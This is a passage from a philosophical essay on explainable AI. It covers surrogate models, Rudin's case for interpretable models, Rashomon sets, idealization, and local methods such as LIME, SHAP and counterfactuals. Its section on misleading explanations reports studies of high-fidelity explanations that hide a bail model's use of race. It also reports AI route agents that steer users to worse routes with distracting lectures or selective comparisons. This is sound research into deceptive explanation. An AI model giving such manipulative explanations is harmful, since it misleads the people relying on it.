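Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* mistakenly lists the bail checklist among surrogates made by distillation, in which a simple model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The mistake matters because what a lay person can learn from the checklist depends on how the court uses it. If the court decides by the checklist, a defendant who reads it sees the actual procedure, so there is no need to measure its fidelity. If the court decides by the forest and hands out the checklist as an explanation, nobody knows how often the checklist matches the forest's decisions. Similar accuracy does not settle this, because two models that are each right in about 90% of cases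 can disagree on as many as 20% if they make their mistakes on different people.

Either method could produce a surrogate if someone replaced the real outcomes with the forest's labels. But the published results would not apply to the surrogate, so the developers would have to measure its fidelity.

### Why keep the opaque model?

If a checklist predicts as well as a forest, a court could use the checklist instead. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the stroke paper, recommends doing this in general in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong a tenth of the time. People who cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case cannot trust the explanation, she argues, and therefore cannot trust the model.

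Only part of this is convincing. The clinic can compare the two labels for each patient and withhold the diagram when they differ, although this would not have helped Rosa. A poor diagram also doesn't show that the model itself is poor, since researchers can test the model's predictions against what actually happens.

Rudin points out that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with secret workings that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could imitate one that does not. Telling a defendant "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" might therefore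 be false, even if the surrogate predicted the score correctly. She prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Researchers can partly check for this problem. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes measures of "internal fidelity", which compare how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's outputs and to the original model's. A surrogate that relied on race where the original relied on criminal history would score poorly even if nearly all its labels matched the original's.

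Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn the objection into a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if a surrogate were completely faithful, the original would not be a black box and would need no surrogate, so any surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is true if a single mismatch makes a surrogate unfaithful, but that standard is very strict. The repaired tree in the example agrees with the forest on 94.5% of test patients, and the clinic knows this. The dilemma also leaves open whether something slightly false can give understanding.

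Rudin's alternative requires a simple model that is good enough. She reports that three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Requiring so many items also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. But COMPAS is an imperfect test of whether simple models can replace complex ones, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if the company published it.

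The comparisons with random forests are better evidence, and they are mixed. In the bail case the simple rule lost almost nothing. On 22 other datasets, Jung and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.92 for forests and 0.87 for checklists with at most five features. They explain the usually modest loss by treating simplification as random noise in a model's scores. If the scores within each class follow bell curves of equal width, then

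AUC after simplifying = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC before) / √(1 + γ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ compares the variance of the noise with the variance of the scores within a class. An AUC of 0.90 falls to about 0.87 if γ is 0.25, and to about 0.82 if γ is 1. Dropping many weak features may therefore cost little, but dropping something important can cost a lot.

The best reason to keep an opaque model is accuracy, but how much accuracy it adds depends on the task. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits her claim mainly to noisy data in tables, such as medical or criminal records, where two people with identical records may have different outcomes. She grants that extremely complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. A hospital could probably replace the diabetes forest without losing much accuracy, but no short checklist will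 replace a network that reads mammograms.

The other replies are weaker. Companies earn money from secret models, which explains the secrecy but does not justify it to a defendant. Simple models can take more expertise and computing time to build, but Rudin answers that in serious decisions a flawed model is worse than the extra work. Some people credit opaque models with finding hidden patterns, but she points out that a well-built simple model might find the same ones.

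Others fear that people will game a model they can read. Rudin thinks a model open to gaming was probably badly designed, since a well-designed credit score should improve only if the person becomes more creditworthy. That is a sound ideal, but models that learn correlations often fall short of it. An applicant might raise her score by changing something that is only correlated with repaying loans, without becoming more likely to repay hers.

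Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. Surrogates could still be useful under either rule, because a patient or loan applicant does not choose the model used to assess her and may need some account of an opaque one while it is in use. Bastani and colleagues' procedure only requires running the model on chosen inputs, so an auditor could build a surrogate without seeing inside the opaque model.

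### Many simple models, one diagram

There is seldom only one good simple model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of good models as all those whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best:

error(M) ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest error found).

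If the best tree is wrong about 10% of cases and ε is 0.05, every tree with an error of up to 10.5% belongs to the set.

This supports Rudin's case for replacement. She argues that if very many complex models fit the data about equally well, some simpler model is probably close to one of them. Noise in the data tends to make the set of well-fitting models larger, because it makes good models harder to tell from slightly better ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the relative size of this set by the "Rashomon ratio", the share of all models of a given type that are good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed the ratio for 19 datasets and found that it fell as the type of model became more complex.

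For surrogates the cause must be partly different. A surrogate of the diabetes forest has a ground truth, the forest's own label, which is the same every time and which anyone with access can look up for any record. Many small trees fit equally well because none can reproduce the whole forest, and different trees can make the same number of errors on different patients. Features that usually occur together add to the choice, since one can often stand in for another. Páez instead says that many surrogates are possible because there is "no known ground truth to which they must respond", and he quotes Letham and colleagues on the variety of good rule lists, but their lists were models of strokes, which are noisy.

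Bastani and colleagues used their algorithm to extract ten trees from the diabetes data and compared them in pairs. On average, only 52% of the questions in corresponding positions were the same. With ten times as many imaginary patients, the figure rose to 67%. An older method reached 25% at best.

Suppose that a second tree in the invented example has a question about blood-pressure drugs in place of the one about cholesterol, and that it also agrees with the forest on 900 patients. The two trees could give different labels to as many as 200 people. Ana happens to see the first tree, so she thinks about her cholesterol. If the clinic had printed the second, she might have asked her doctor about her tablets. Neither diagram shows that the other exists, so she cannot tell whether a feature is in almost every good tree or appeared in hers by chance.

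She may also read too much into a feature's absence from the tree. In the companion paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the features, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and changing it in the corresponding forests moved the predicted grade by an average of about half a point out of 20. In the other three forests, changing it moved the grade by about a quarter of a point, although gender did not appear in their trees. A student who saw one of those three trees could wrongly conclude that gender made no difference.

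The same multiplicity affects the models that make the decisions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models may give a person different predictions, or the same prediction based on different evidence. A bank using one model might refuse a loan that it would have granted using another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that this gives the applicant grounds to question the decision itself. Several surrogates of a single model differ only in how they explain its decision.

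Lay people seem to dislike arbitrary choices of this kind. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed people in the position of decision subjects, who thought that multiplicity made outcomes less fair. They strongly opposed simply using one model, and also opposed settling outcomes at random. The survey was about models that make decisions, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would feel about receiving one explanation out of many.

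Letham and colleagues suggest a possible remedy. Combining the predictions of many good rule lists raised their AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, matching the random forest. Nobody could read the combined model, but they proposed showing users several of its lists as examples. A clinic could likewise give Ana three trees and point out which questions recur. She would have more to read and might find the differences confusing. Bastani and colleagues showed each participant only one tree, so their experiment did not test whether people draw better inferences from three.

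## Whether a false simplification can give understanding

A tree with two questions misdescribes the forest it imitates in at least two ways. The forest does not work by asking those two questions, and it labels some patients differently. If everything in an explanation had to be true, no lay person could use the tree to understand the forest. The pragmatic account therefore depends on some falsehoods helping people understand, and it needs a way to distinguish these from falsehoods that only make people think they understand.

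### Felicitous falsehoods

Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, gives the best-known argument that some falsehoods are helpful. She calls these "felicitous falsehoods". They depart from the facts in some ways but share certain features with them, and they display those features so that people can notice and reason about them. A falsehood is true enough if its departures from the facts do not matter for the purpose at hand. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Elgin's later book, also titled *True Enough*, gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points with no size. This is true enough for calculating an orbit, but an engineer landing a probe on Mars could not use it.

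London's Tube map is another example. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that it not only leaves out detail but also draws neat, straight lines for tunnels that rarely run straight. Passengers can rely on it to find out where to change trains, but not to judge whether two stations are close enough to walk between.

Elgin does not regard such falsehoods as a concession to human weakness. In *True Enough* (2017), she writes that scientists expect better models, not "the unvarnished truth", to replace the current ones. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns in fluid dynamics or population biology. One reason, given in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, is that many real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions. A complete record of every molecule in a river would include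 the eddies but would not make them stand out.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik takes a similar view, and *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells one of her examples. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for those that have not. It seems odd that natural selection would produce such generosity. In 1984 Wilkinson modelled it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which refusing to help is better in any single round, but helping those who help you is better in the long run. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and form an infinite population. In real populations, chance and the shuffling of genes also affect which traits spread. Modellers leave these factors out because they make a difference, and including them would hide the effect of the long-term benefit.

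Strevens is stricter and allows falsehoods only about factors that make no difference to what the model explains. His standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. It assumes that molecules do not interact. A more accurate equation adds corrections for their interactions:

PV = nRT(1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …),

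where B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish, so the false assumption correctly indicates that interactions hardly matter there. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists need a different law. Strevens would therefore accept the ideal gas law for a thin gas, but he has less room than Potochnik for a model that leaves out something important.

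### Which claims have to be true

Many philosophers allow an account that gives understanding to contain some falsehoods but insist that its central claims be true. Páez calls them moderate factivists and includes Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that idealized models give understanding only "in an honorific sense". People who hold this position can still use false models. Nawar (2021) divides the view that Elgin attacks into the thesis that a state such as true belief or knowledge has fundamental value and the thesis that belief aims at truth. Someone could hold both and still use a false model to reach true beliefs.

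Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire seems to support the view that understanding requires truth. Suppose the owner believes that faulty wiring caused the fire, but an arsonist started it. She does not understand why her house burned down, however coherent her explanation is. Elgin can agree, because the explanation is not true enough for any purpose the owner is likely to have. She would conclude from it that new wiring would have saved the house.

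Now suppose the wiring did cause the fire, but the owner pictures electricity as water that heats up when it squeezes through a narrow pipe. The picture is false, yet she correctly infers that a thicker cable would have made the fire less likely. A moderate factivist can say she understands, because her central claim, that the wiring overheated, is true. The two sides therefore agree about both versions of the fire.

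An engineer who uses Newtonian physics is a harder case. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, note that this physics is good enough for much everyday engineering, but not for high-precision work at very large or very small scales. A bridge designer who uses it treats gravity as a force between masses. According to general relativity, masses curve space and time instead, so a central claim of her theory is false. But she can work out how a heavier deck or more widely spaced pillars would affect the bridge, and it would be odd to deny that she understands why it stands.

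A moderate factivist could reply that the nature of gravity is not central to understanding bridges. The central claim is that a deck twice as heavy needs twice the support, and any error in that is too small for a builder to measure. I find this reply convincing, but it defines the central claims as those the engineer's inferences depend on. The moderate view then comes close to that of Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who require the conclusions to be true but not the assumptions.

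The same point applies to the clinic's tree. Its diagram could be captioned "The model checks your age and then your cholesterol", which is false, or "For most patients, age and cholesterol settle the label", which is true. Moderate factivists should prefer the second caption. Pragmatists should too, because it gives a patient some reason to ask whether she is an exception. Páez notes that dropping the demand for truth is more controversial for understanding why one thing happened than for understanding a whole system. A patient who asks only "Why was I labelled high risk?" wants to understand why one thing happened, much like the owner of the burned house.

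### Whether surrogates are idealizations

Páez argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the two main kinds of idealization. Galilean idealizations are distortions that scientists introduce because a problem is too hard to solve in full, and they hope to remove them once their mathematics or computers improve. Aristotelian idealizations keep only the factors that make a difference, as Strevens recommends.

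Páez says surrogates are not Galilean, because the full model already runs well and nobody is waiting for better computers. If developers put back everything the surrogate leaves out, they would have the model they wanted to explain. This seems right, although they can put back some of it, for instance by adding the question about hypothyroidism to the clinic's tree. Better computers would not let the clinic add a hundred more questions, because the limit is the reader's patience.

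Páez's argument against the Aristotelian kind of idealization is weaker. An Aristotelian idealization has to identify the factors that truly make a difference, and he thinks only one set of them can be correct. But developers can extract many equally good surrogates from one model, which he attributes to the lack of a ground truth. He concludes that a surrogate's value cannot lie only in how well it matches its target, and must come from its use.

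The forest's own labels are a ground truth, however, and anyone with access to the forest can test whether a feature makes a difference by changing it and running the forest again. Rosa is over 50 and has both high cholesterol and hypothyroidism. If either condition were removed from her record, the forest would still label her high risk because of the other. So her age and cholesterol are enough for the label, and so are her age and hypothyroidism. Both explanations are minimal and true, so the existence of several good explanations does not rule out a ground truth.

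Páez is still right that the two-question tree is not an Aristotelian idealization, but the reason is that it leaves out hypothyroidism, which makes a difference to many patients' labels. In this respect it is more like the bat model than the ideal gas law. Part of his conclusion also holds. Two equally faithful trees can differ from the forest on different patients, and how much each of these errors matters depends on what the tree is used for, so a thyroid clinic and a general practice might have good reason to choose different trees.

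### Model, target and user

Páez's alternative comes from philosophers such as Ronald Giere and Mauricio Suárez, who say that a person uses a model to represent its target for some purpose. An older view left out the user and held that a model represents its target because the two are similar or have the same structure. Giere and Suárez's view suits surrogates better, since a decision tree and a neural network may have little structure in common. Suárez says that a model must allow "competent and informed agents" to draw specific inferences about its target.

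Tarja Knuuttila objects that if a person's intentions are enough to make one thing represent another, the fact that a model represents something does little to explain how anyone can *learn* from it. A developer could declare that a coin toss represents the diabetes forest. Knuuttila prefers to think of models as epistemic tools, which people build and manipulate to find something out. Engineers, for example, leave known and manageable variables out of a model if including them would make it cumbersome without affecting the accuracy they need.

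Páez adopts this idea and holds that a surrogate's value lies in the successful use it makes possible. But if the tree leads to success and the coin does not, this has to be because the tree's labels match the forest's in the cases that matter to the user. That match is a relation between the two models. The user's purpose helps decide which parts of the match to examine, but it cannot replace the match.

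Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses James Nguyen's more informative version of the three-place view, in which a model comes with a key that translates facts about the model into claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted supports the same conclusions as an ordinary one if the viewer knows how to convert the colours. In Schelling's checkerboard model, segregation is inevitable, but the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation.

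Sullivan applies the idea to machine-learning models of the world, but it also works for surrogate models. "Everyone over 50 with normal cholesterol is low risk" is true in the clinic's tree, and someone with the key could translate it into "the forest labels most such people low risk". A false model can lead to true conclusions this way, which should satisfy many factivists. But the patient needs the key, which a diagram alone does not provide.

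### Explanation methods as scientific models

Fleisher uses the comparison with science to defend explanation methods in general. He defines a model as transparent to a stakeholder if and only if that person can understand it well enough. He then answers what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that explanation methods probably cannot give much understanding because they build a model that computes a different function from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference, since the ideal gas law and the bat model also misdescribe how their targets work and make imperfect predictions, yet people still learn from them.

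His main example is LIME, a tool that builds a simple model of how the original model behaves around a single case. It alters the input many times, runs the original model on each version, and fits a weighted sum of features to the outputs, counting the versions closest to the original input most heavily. In one well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

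Fleisher finds three signs of good idealization in LIME. Its output is simple enough to follow, it "flags" features that do not matter by setting their influence to zero, and it focuses on the patterns that interest the user, such as how a small change in income affects a loan decision. He treats these signs as evidence, not proof, because a model that is just wrong can also be simple.

The second mark is the least convincing for lay people. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she recognizes that the ideal gas law deliberately sets their interaction to zero. A patient who sees a diagram without hypothyroidism cannot tell whether it has no effect or whether the designer left it out to save space. LIME's zero weights can also mislead, because a feature that has no effect when it changes slightly may have a large effect when it changes a lot.

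Fleisher argues that there is no objection *in principle* to these methods, but concedes that current ones often disagree with one another and that some are vulnerable to manipulation. He also requires an explanation to be strictly true when it is used to justify a decision. If a lender justifies refusing an applicant by telling her that her income was too low, then her low income must really have driven the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare explanation methods to scientific models, but they are more pessimistic. They argue that such models are useful to experts who know where they fail and can mislead lay users who do not. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis, since the ideal gas law is also a poor guide for someone who does not know that it fails at high pressures.

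### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan (2024) tries to explain when a falsehood is acceptable. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption. The distortion was harmful because people wanted to know who was responsible for how much pollution.

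Sullivan asks developers to state an explanation's purpose, choose a kind of idealization that suits that purpose, turn the standards for that kind into a test, and check that the explanation does not mislead users. An explanation that fails at any stage is a failed idealization, and it can deceive people even if nobody meant it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, also distinguishes unintentional from intentional deception.

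For the third stage, Sullivan derives several possible rules from Strevens's theory. If b is the opaque model and e is the model that explains it, then:

- *Map* requires that b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination* requires that b keep its output when developers remove any of the features that e treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob* requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold.

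Rosa's actual record satisfies the first two rules. The tree and the forest both label her high risk, and the forest still does if her hypothyroidism, which the tree ignores, is removed from her record. Yet she is wrong about what would happen if her cholesterol were normal. Developers using Map would detect the problem only if they applied it to altered records as well as real ones.

Purpose also affects what a simplification can leave out. Advice about how to get a better result can omit the main reason for a decision if that reason is something the person cannot change, such as her age. Sullivan thinks this is legitimate as long as the person knows she is receiving advice and not an account of why the model made its decision.

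### Experiments with misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how easily an explanation with high fidelity can mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and they unanimously rejected race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. They wrote it as readable rules so they could also find out what people thought of the model itself.

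Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
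| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is too large to ignore. Fidelity hardly varied, so it cannot explain the result, and the students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

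They also proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose a permitted feature x₁ and a forbidden feature x₂ have the same value for every real person. The model gives the label 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation gives the label 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree about everyone, but they would disagree about a hypothetical person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The explanation therefore gives the wrong answer when a defendant asks about such a person, as in "Would you have released me if I were white and everything else about me were the same?"

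The experiment measured trust, not understanding, but on the pragmatic account the third explanation was flawed because it supports false inferences about race. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations and ask, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that being able to ask questions may protect people from misleading explanations, although six students are too few to establish that.

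*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study in which 50 people saw maps with several routes and the time each would take. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent's recommendation, which was typically a longer route, and chose again. One agent gave a long, truthful but uninformative lecture on topics such as traffic signals. Another compared its route only with worse ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. An agent that discussed formulas changed them 15% of the time, and one that flattered the user 18%. When an agent recommended a bad route but simply listed the routes by speed in a table, people switched 10.7% of the time.

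The lecture contained no falsehoods, so it is a problem for the view that truth is enough to protect users. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites related findings that people who read long explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. Even a true explanation or a faithful surrogate is unsafe if it directs attention away from what the user needs to know.

### Which errors are harmless

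*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two kinds of failed explanation. Some are faithful to the model but nobody can use them, and others are friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. To avoid both, a developer can list the questions a person needs to answer for her purpose, then compare the answers she would get using the surrogate with those she would get using the model. An error in the surrogate is harmless for that purpose if it does not change any of those answers enough to matter.

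| Purpose | Harmless error | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out how to change one's own label | The tree mislabels a group of patients to which the reader does not and will not belong | The tree leaves out a condition that would keep her label the same whatever she did |
| Contesting a decision | The explanation shows the questions in the wrong order | The explanation replaces race with criminal record |
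| Deciding whether to deploy a model | The surrogate makes a few mistakes, spread evenly across groups | The surrogate hides a feature that the model should not use |

The same omission can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. Ana has a healthy thyroid, so a tree that leaves out hypothyroidism still gives her the right answer about her cholesterol. An auditor who wants to know how the forest treats thyroid patients would learn nothing useful from that tree.

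Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. This requirement applies even to Ana, who gets the right answer without knowing any of this, because she and Rosa read the same diagram, reason in the same way and cannot tell which of them is right. The clinic could avoid this problem by testing each patient's altered record first and giving Rosa a different diagram. Even then, Ana would need to know about the limit, because her diagram would become misleading if she later developed hypothyroidism.

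Rosa also has to be able to apply the warning to herself. She could not tell from "This diagram agrees with the model for 90% of patients" whether she was in the other 10%, but she could from "Do not use this diagram if you have an underactive thyroid." The law students' experience suggests that printing a warning is not enough, so the clinic should also give the diagram to some patients with an underactive thyroid and see whether they still draw conclusions from it.

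## Whether one decision can be understood without the whole model

Instead of giving Rosa a tree, the clinic could change the cholesterol entry in her record from high to normal, run the forest again, and tell her that she would still be "high risk". This answer is right, unlike the one she drew from the tree, and she doesn't need to know how the forest treats anyone else. Many of the best-known explanation tools are local in this way. But Páez argues that nobody can understand a single decision without some understanding of the whole model.

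### Feature weights and heat maps

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant, here called Lena, who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model computes a score, in thousands of dollars:

score = salary + 5 × balance − 225.

The bank grants the loan if the score is zero or higher. Lena's score is 75 + 125 − 225 = −25, so the bank refuses her. Real opaque models are far more complicated, but a short formula lets the reader check what Lena can learn from each kind of explanation.

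LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs around one case, would find a weight of 1 for salary and 5 for balance. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between a person's output and the average output among the features. To find each feature's share, it adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature makes. Suppose the average applicant earns $70,000 and has $32,000 in the bank, which gives a score of 5. Lena scores 30 points lower. Her salary adds 5 points and her balance subtracts 35.

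Both sets of numbers are correct, but LIME's weights describe how the score would respond to a change, while SHAP's shares describe what sets Lena apart from the average. If she sees only "balance: −35", she may think she needs another $35,000, when $5,000 would be enough.

Lena's model is a straight-line formula, so LIME's weights hold everywhere. In a model with curves, the weights depend on how wide a range around the person's own case the tool covers. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a curve at the same point, over wider and narrower ranges. Some lines sloped up and others down. One predicted a score of −10 where the true score was 91.5. They compare this to answering a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out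 northward may turn back on itself.

For images, developers often use heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that counted for or against the output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a train in which the map marks the rails. The network may have learned to recognise trains partly by the rails, and it identified a train in another photograph where there were only lines that looked like rails. A map of a chest X-ray is harder to read. Páez cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who point out that even the hottest area contains both useful and useless detail, and the map doesn't show which part of that area the network relied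 on.

Páez's most serious objection to local methods is that they are unstable. When Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input data, a common step that did not affect the model's performance, several methods attributed predictions to the wrong features. Ghorbani and colleagues produced pairs of images that look identical and receive the same label but very different explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that small changes to the input can also lead to very different counterfactual explanations.

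These results are more serious for some methods than for others. If a tool gives two different explanations of which pixels mattered when the model has computed the same thing, at least one of them is probably wrong. But two different counterfactual explanations can both be true, because there is usually more than one change to the input that would give a different result.

### The smallest change that would have helped

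A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

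Here x is the person's actual input, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far the altered input x′ is from x. The first term penalises x′ if it fails to produce y′, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where k runs over the features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much people normally differ on feature k: it is the median of their distances from the median person. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the feature varies widely. This distance also tends to favour solutions that alter few features, which are easier to explain.

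Suppose the deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances. Lena could reach a score of zero with $25,000 more salary, at a distance of 25/20 = 1.25, or with $5,000 more in the bank, at a distance of 5/10 = 0.5. The program changes the balance because that distance is smaller. With λ = 0.001 it returns $28,000, which is not enough. With λ = 0.01 it returns $29,800, and with λ = 0.1, $29,980. The bank can round this up and tell her that it would have granted the loan with $30,000 in her account.

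The explanation Lena receives depends on how distance is measured. If applicants' balances had a deviation of only $2,500, the extra savings would lie at a distance of 2, and she would hear about her salary instead, even though neither she nor the model had changed.

The method gave a worse result when Wachter and colleagues tested it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. For each student, they looked for changes that would have produced an average prediction. Using plain squared differences, the program lowered one strong student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. Using the distance described above, it left her grades alone and lowered her test score from 48 to 32.4. For black students, the program also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network.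 Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" describes a network trained to predict diabetes among women of Pima heritage. One of the counterfactual explanations states that a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3 two hours after a test drink. The explanation is brief and true of the network, but few patients would know what to do with it.

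### Páez's argument from Grimm

The philosopher Stephen Grimm argued in 2011 that understanding-why is a small-scale version of objectual understanding, which means grasping how the parts of a whole system depend on one another. Páez adopts this view, using a case much like de Regt's student who knows only that carbon dioxide is warming the earth. Someone who knows nothing about the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Understanding why the earth is warming therefore partly means understanding the atmosphere.

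Páez concludes that understanding a model's decision likewise requires some objectual understanding of the model, and he denies that people can acquire this by trying out inputs. In 2019 he wrote that doing so is not "genuine counterfactual reasoning", which he takes to be purely theoretical and based on knowledge of how the model works. In his later paper on toy surrogates, he says that users who tinker with the input find only "piecemeal correlations", whereas a surrogate tree gives them general rules. Each branch they did not take in the tree is a counterfactual case.

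When the clinic changes one entry in Rosa's record, holds the others fixed and runs the forest again, it is doing an experiment, so "correlations" is the wrong word for what it finds. A correlation is a pattern in what people have merely observed, as when a bank notices that applicants with large balances tend to repay. The clinic's result is true of that forest, and anyone who repeats the test will get it again.

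Páez's deeper reason for his view is that a counterfactual needs a space of possibilities, which only laws or a full causal model can supply. This is plausible in the climate case, where we cannot rerun the last century without factories and so depend on a theory of the climate. But a stored classifier, such as the clinic's forest, supplies the space of possibilities itself, because it fixes an output for every possible input, and the clinic can look up any of them.

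An earlier section of Páez's 2019 paper seems to conflict with his conclusion. Discussing ways to understand things without explanations, he recommends "direct manipulation or tinkering" as an obvious source of causal knowledge, and writes that adjusting a lever, a button or an input variable is a way to begin understanding how a system works. This seems to apply as much to a classifier as to a machine with levers.

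### True answers and false generalizations

"Piecemeal" is the more accurate part of Páez's phrase. Rosa has high cholesterol and an underactive thyroid, and at her age either one is enough for a high-risk label.

| Change to Rosa's record | Forest's label |
|---|---|
| None | High risk |
| Normal cholesterol | High risk |
| Healthy thyroid | High risk |
| Normal cholesterol and healthy thyroid | Low risk |

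If Rosa asks about her cholesterol and then about her thyroid, she gets two true answers, and she may well conclude that neither condition has anything to do with her label. She would learn otherwise only by asking the last question, which she has no particular reason to ask. Even if each of the forest's 384 features had only one alternative value, there would be 384 single changes to try and 73,536 pairs. Someone who tries only a few has a weak basis for any general conclusion, as Páez says.

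A computer can easily run the 73,536 pairs, and Páez concedes in a footnote that developers can use such results as cumulative evidence for a hypothesis about which features matter. He still prefers a global explanation because it is more systematic.

Rosa needs a small piece of general knowledge, though, which is that the forest labels people her age high risk if they have either condition. With this she can answer all four questions in the table. She also knows how some features depend on one another in producing a label, so Grimm could count this as objectual understanding on a small scale. She doesn't know how the forest labels people of 30, or how prescriptions affect anyone's label. The clinic's two-question tree describes the whole forest but would mislead her about her own case.

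Grimm's thesis may therefore be right without supporting Páez's further claim that people should understand a model globally before they use local methods. Páez could reply that a picture of the whole model helps people see which questions are worth asking. This is an advantage only if the picture includes the features that matter to them.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman takes a position between the two. Páez quotes his 2022 paper *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, which holds that a counterfactual is "only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". Lena's counterfactual passes this test. It suggests that more savings would help and that $30,000 is about enough, and both are true of the lender's formula. But the counterfactual covers only a single point, so with a less regular model she could generalize wrongly, for instance if the bank also refused people with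 $40,000. The bank could guard against this by giving her the range of balances for which the answer holds.

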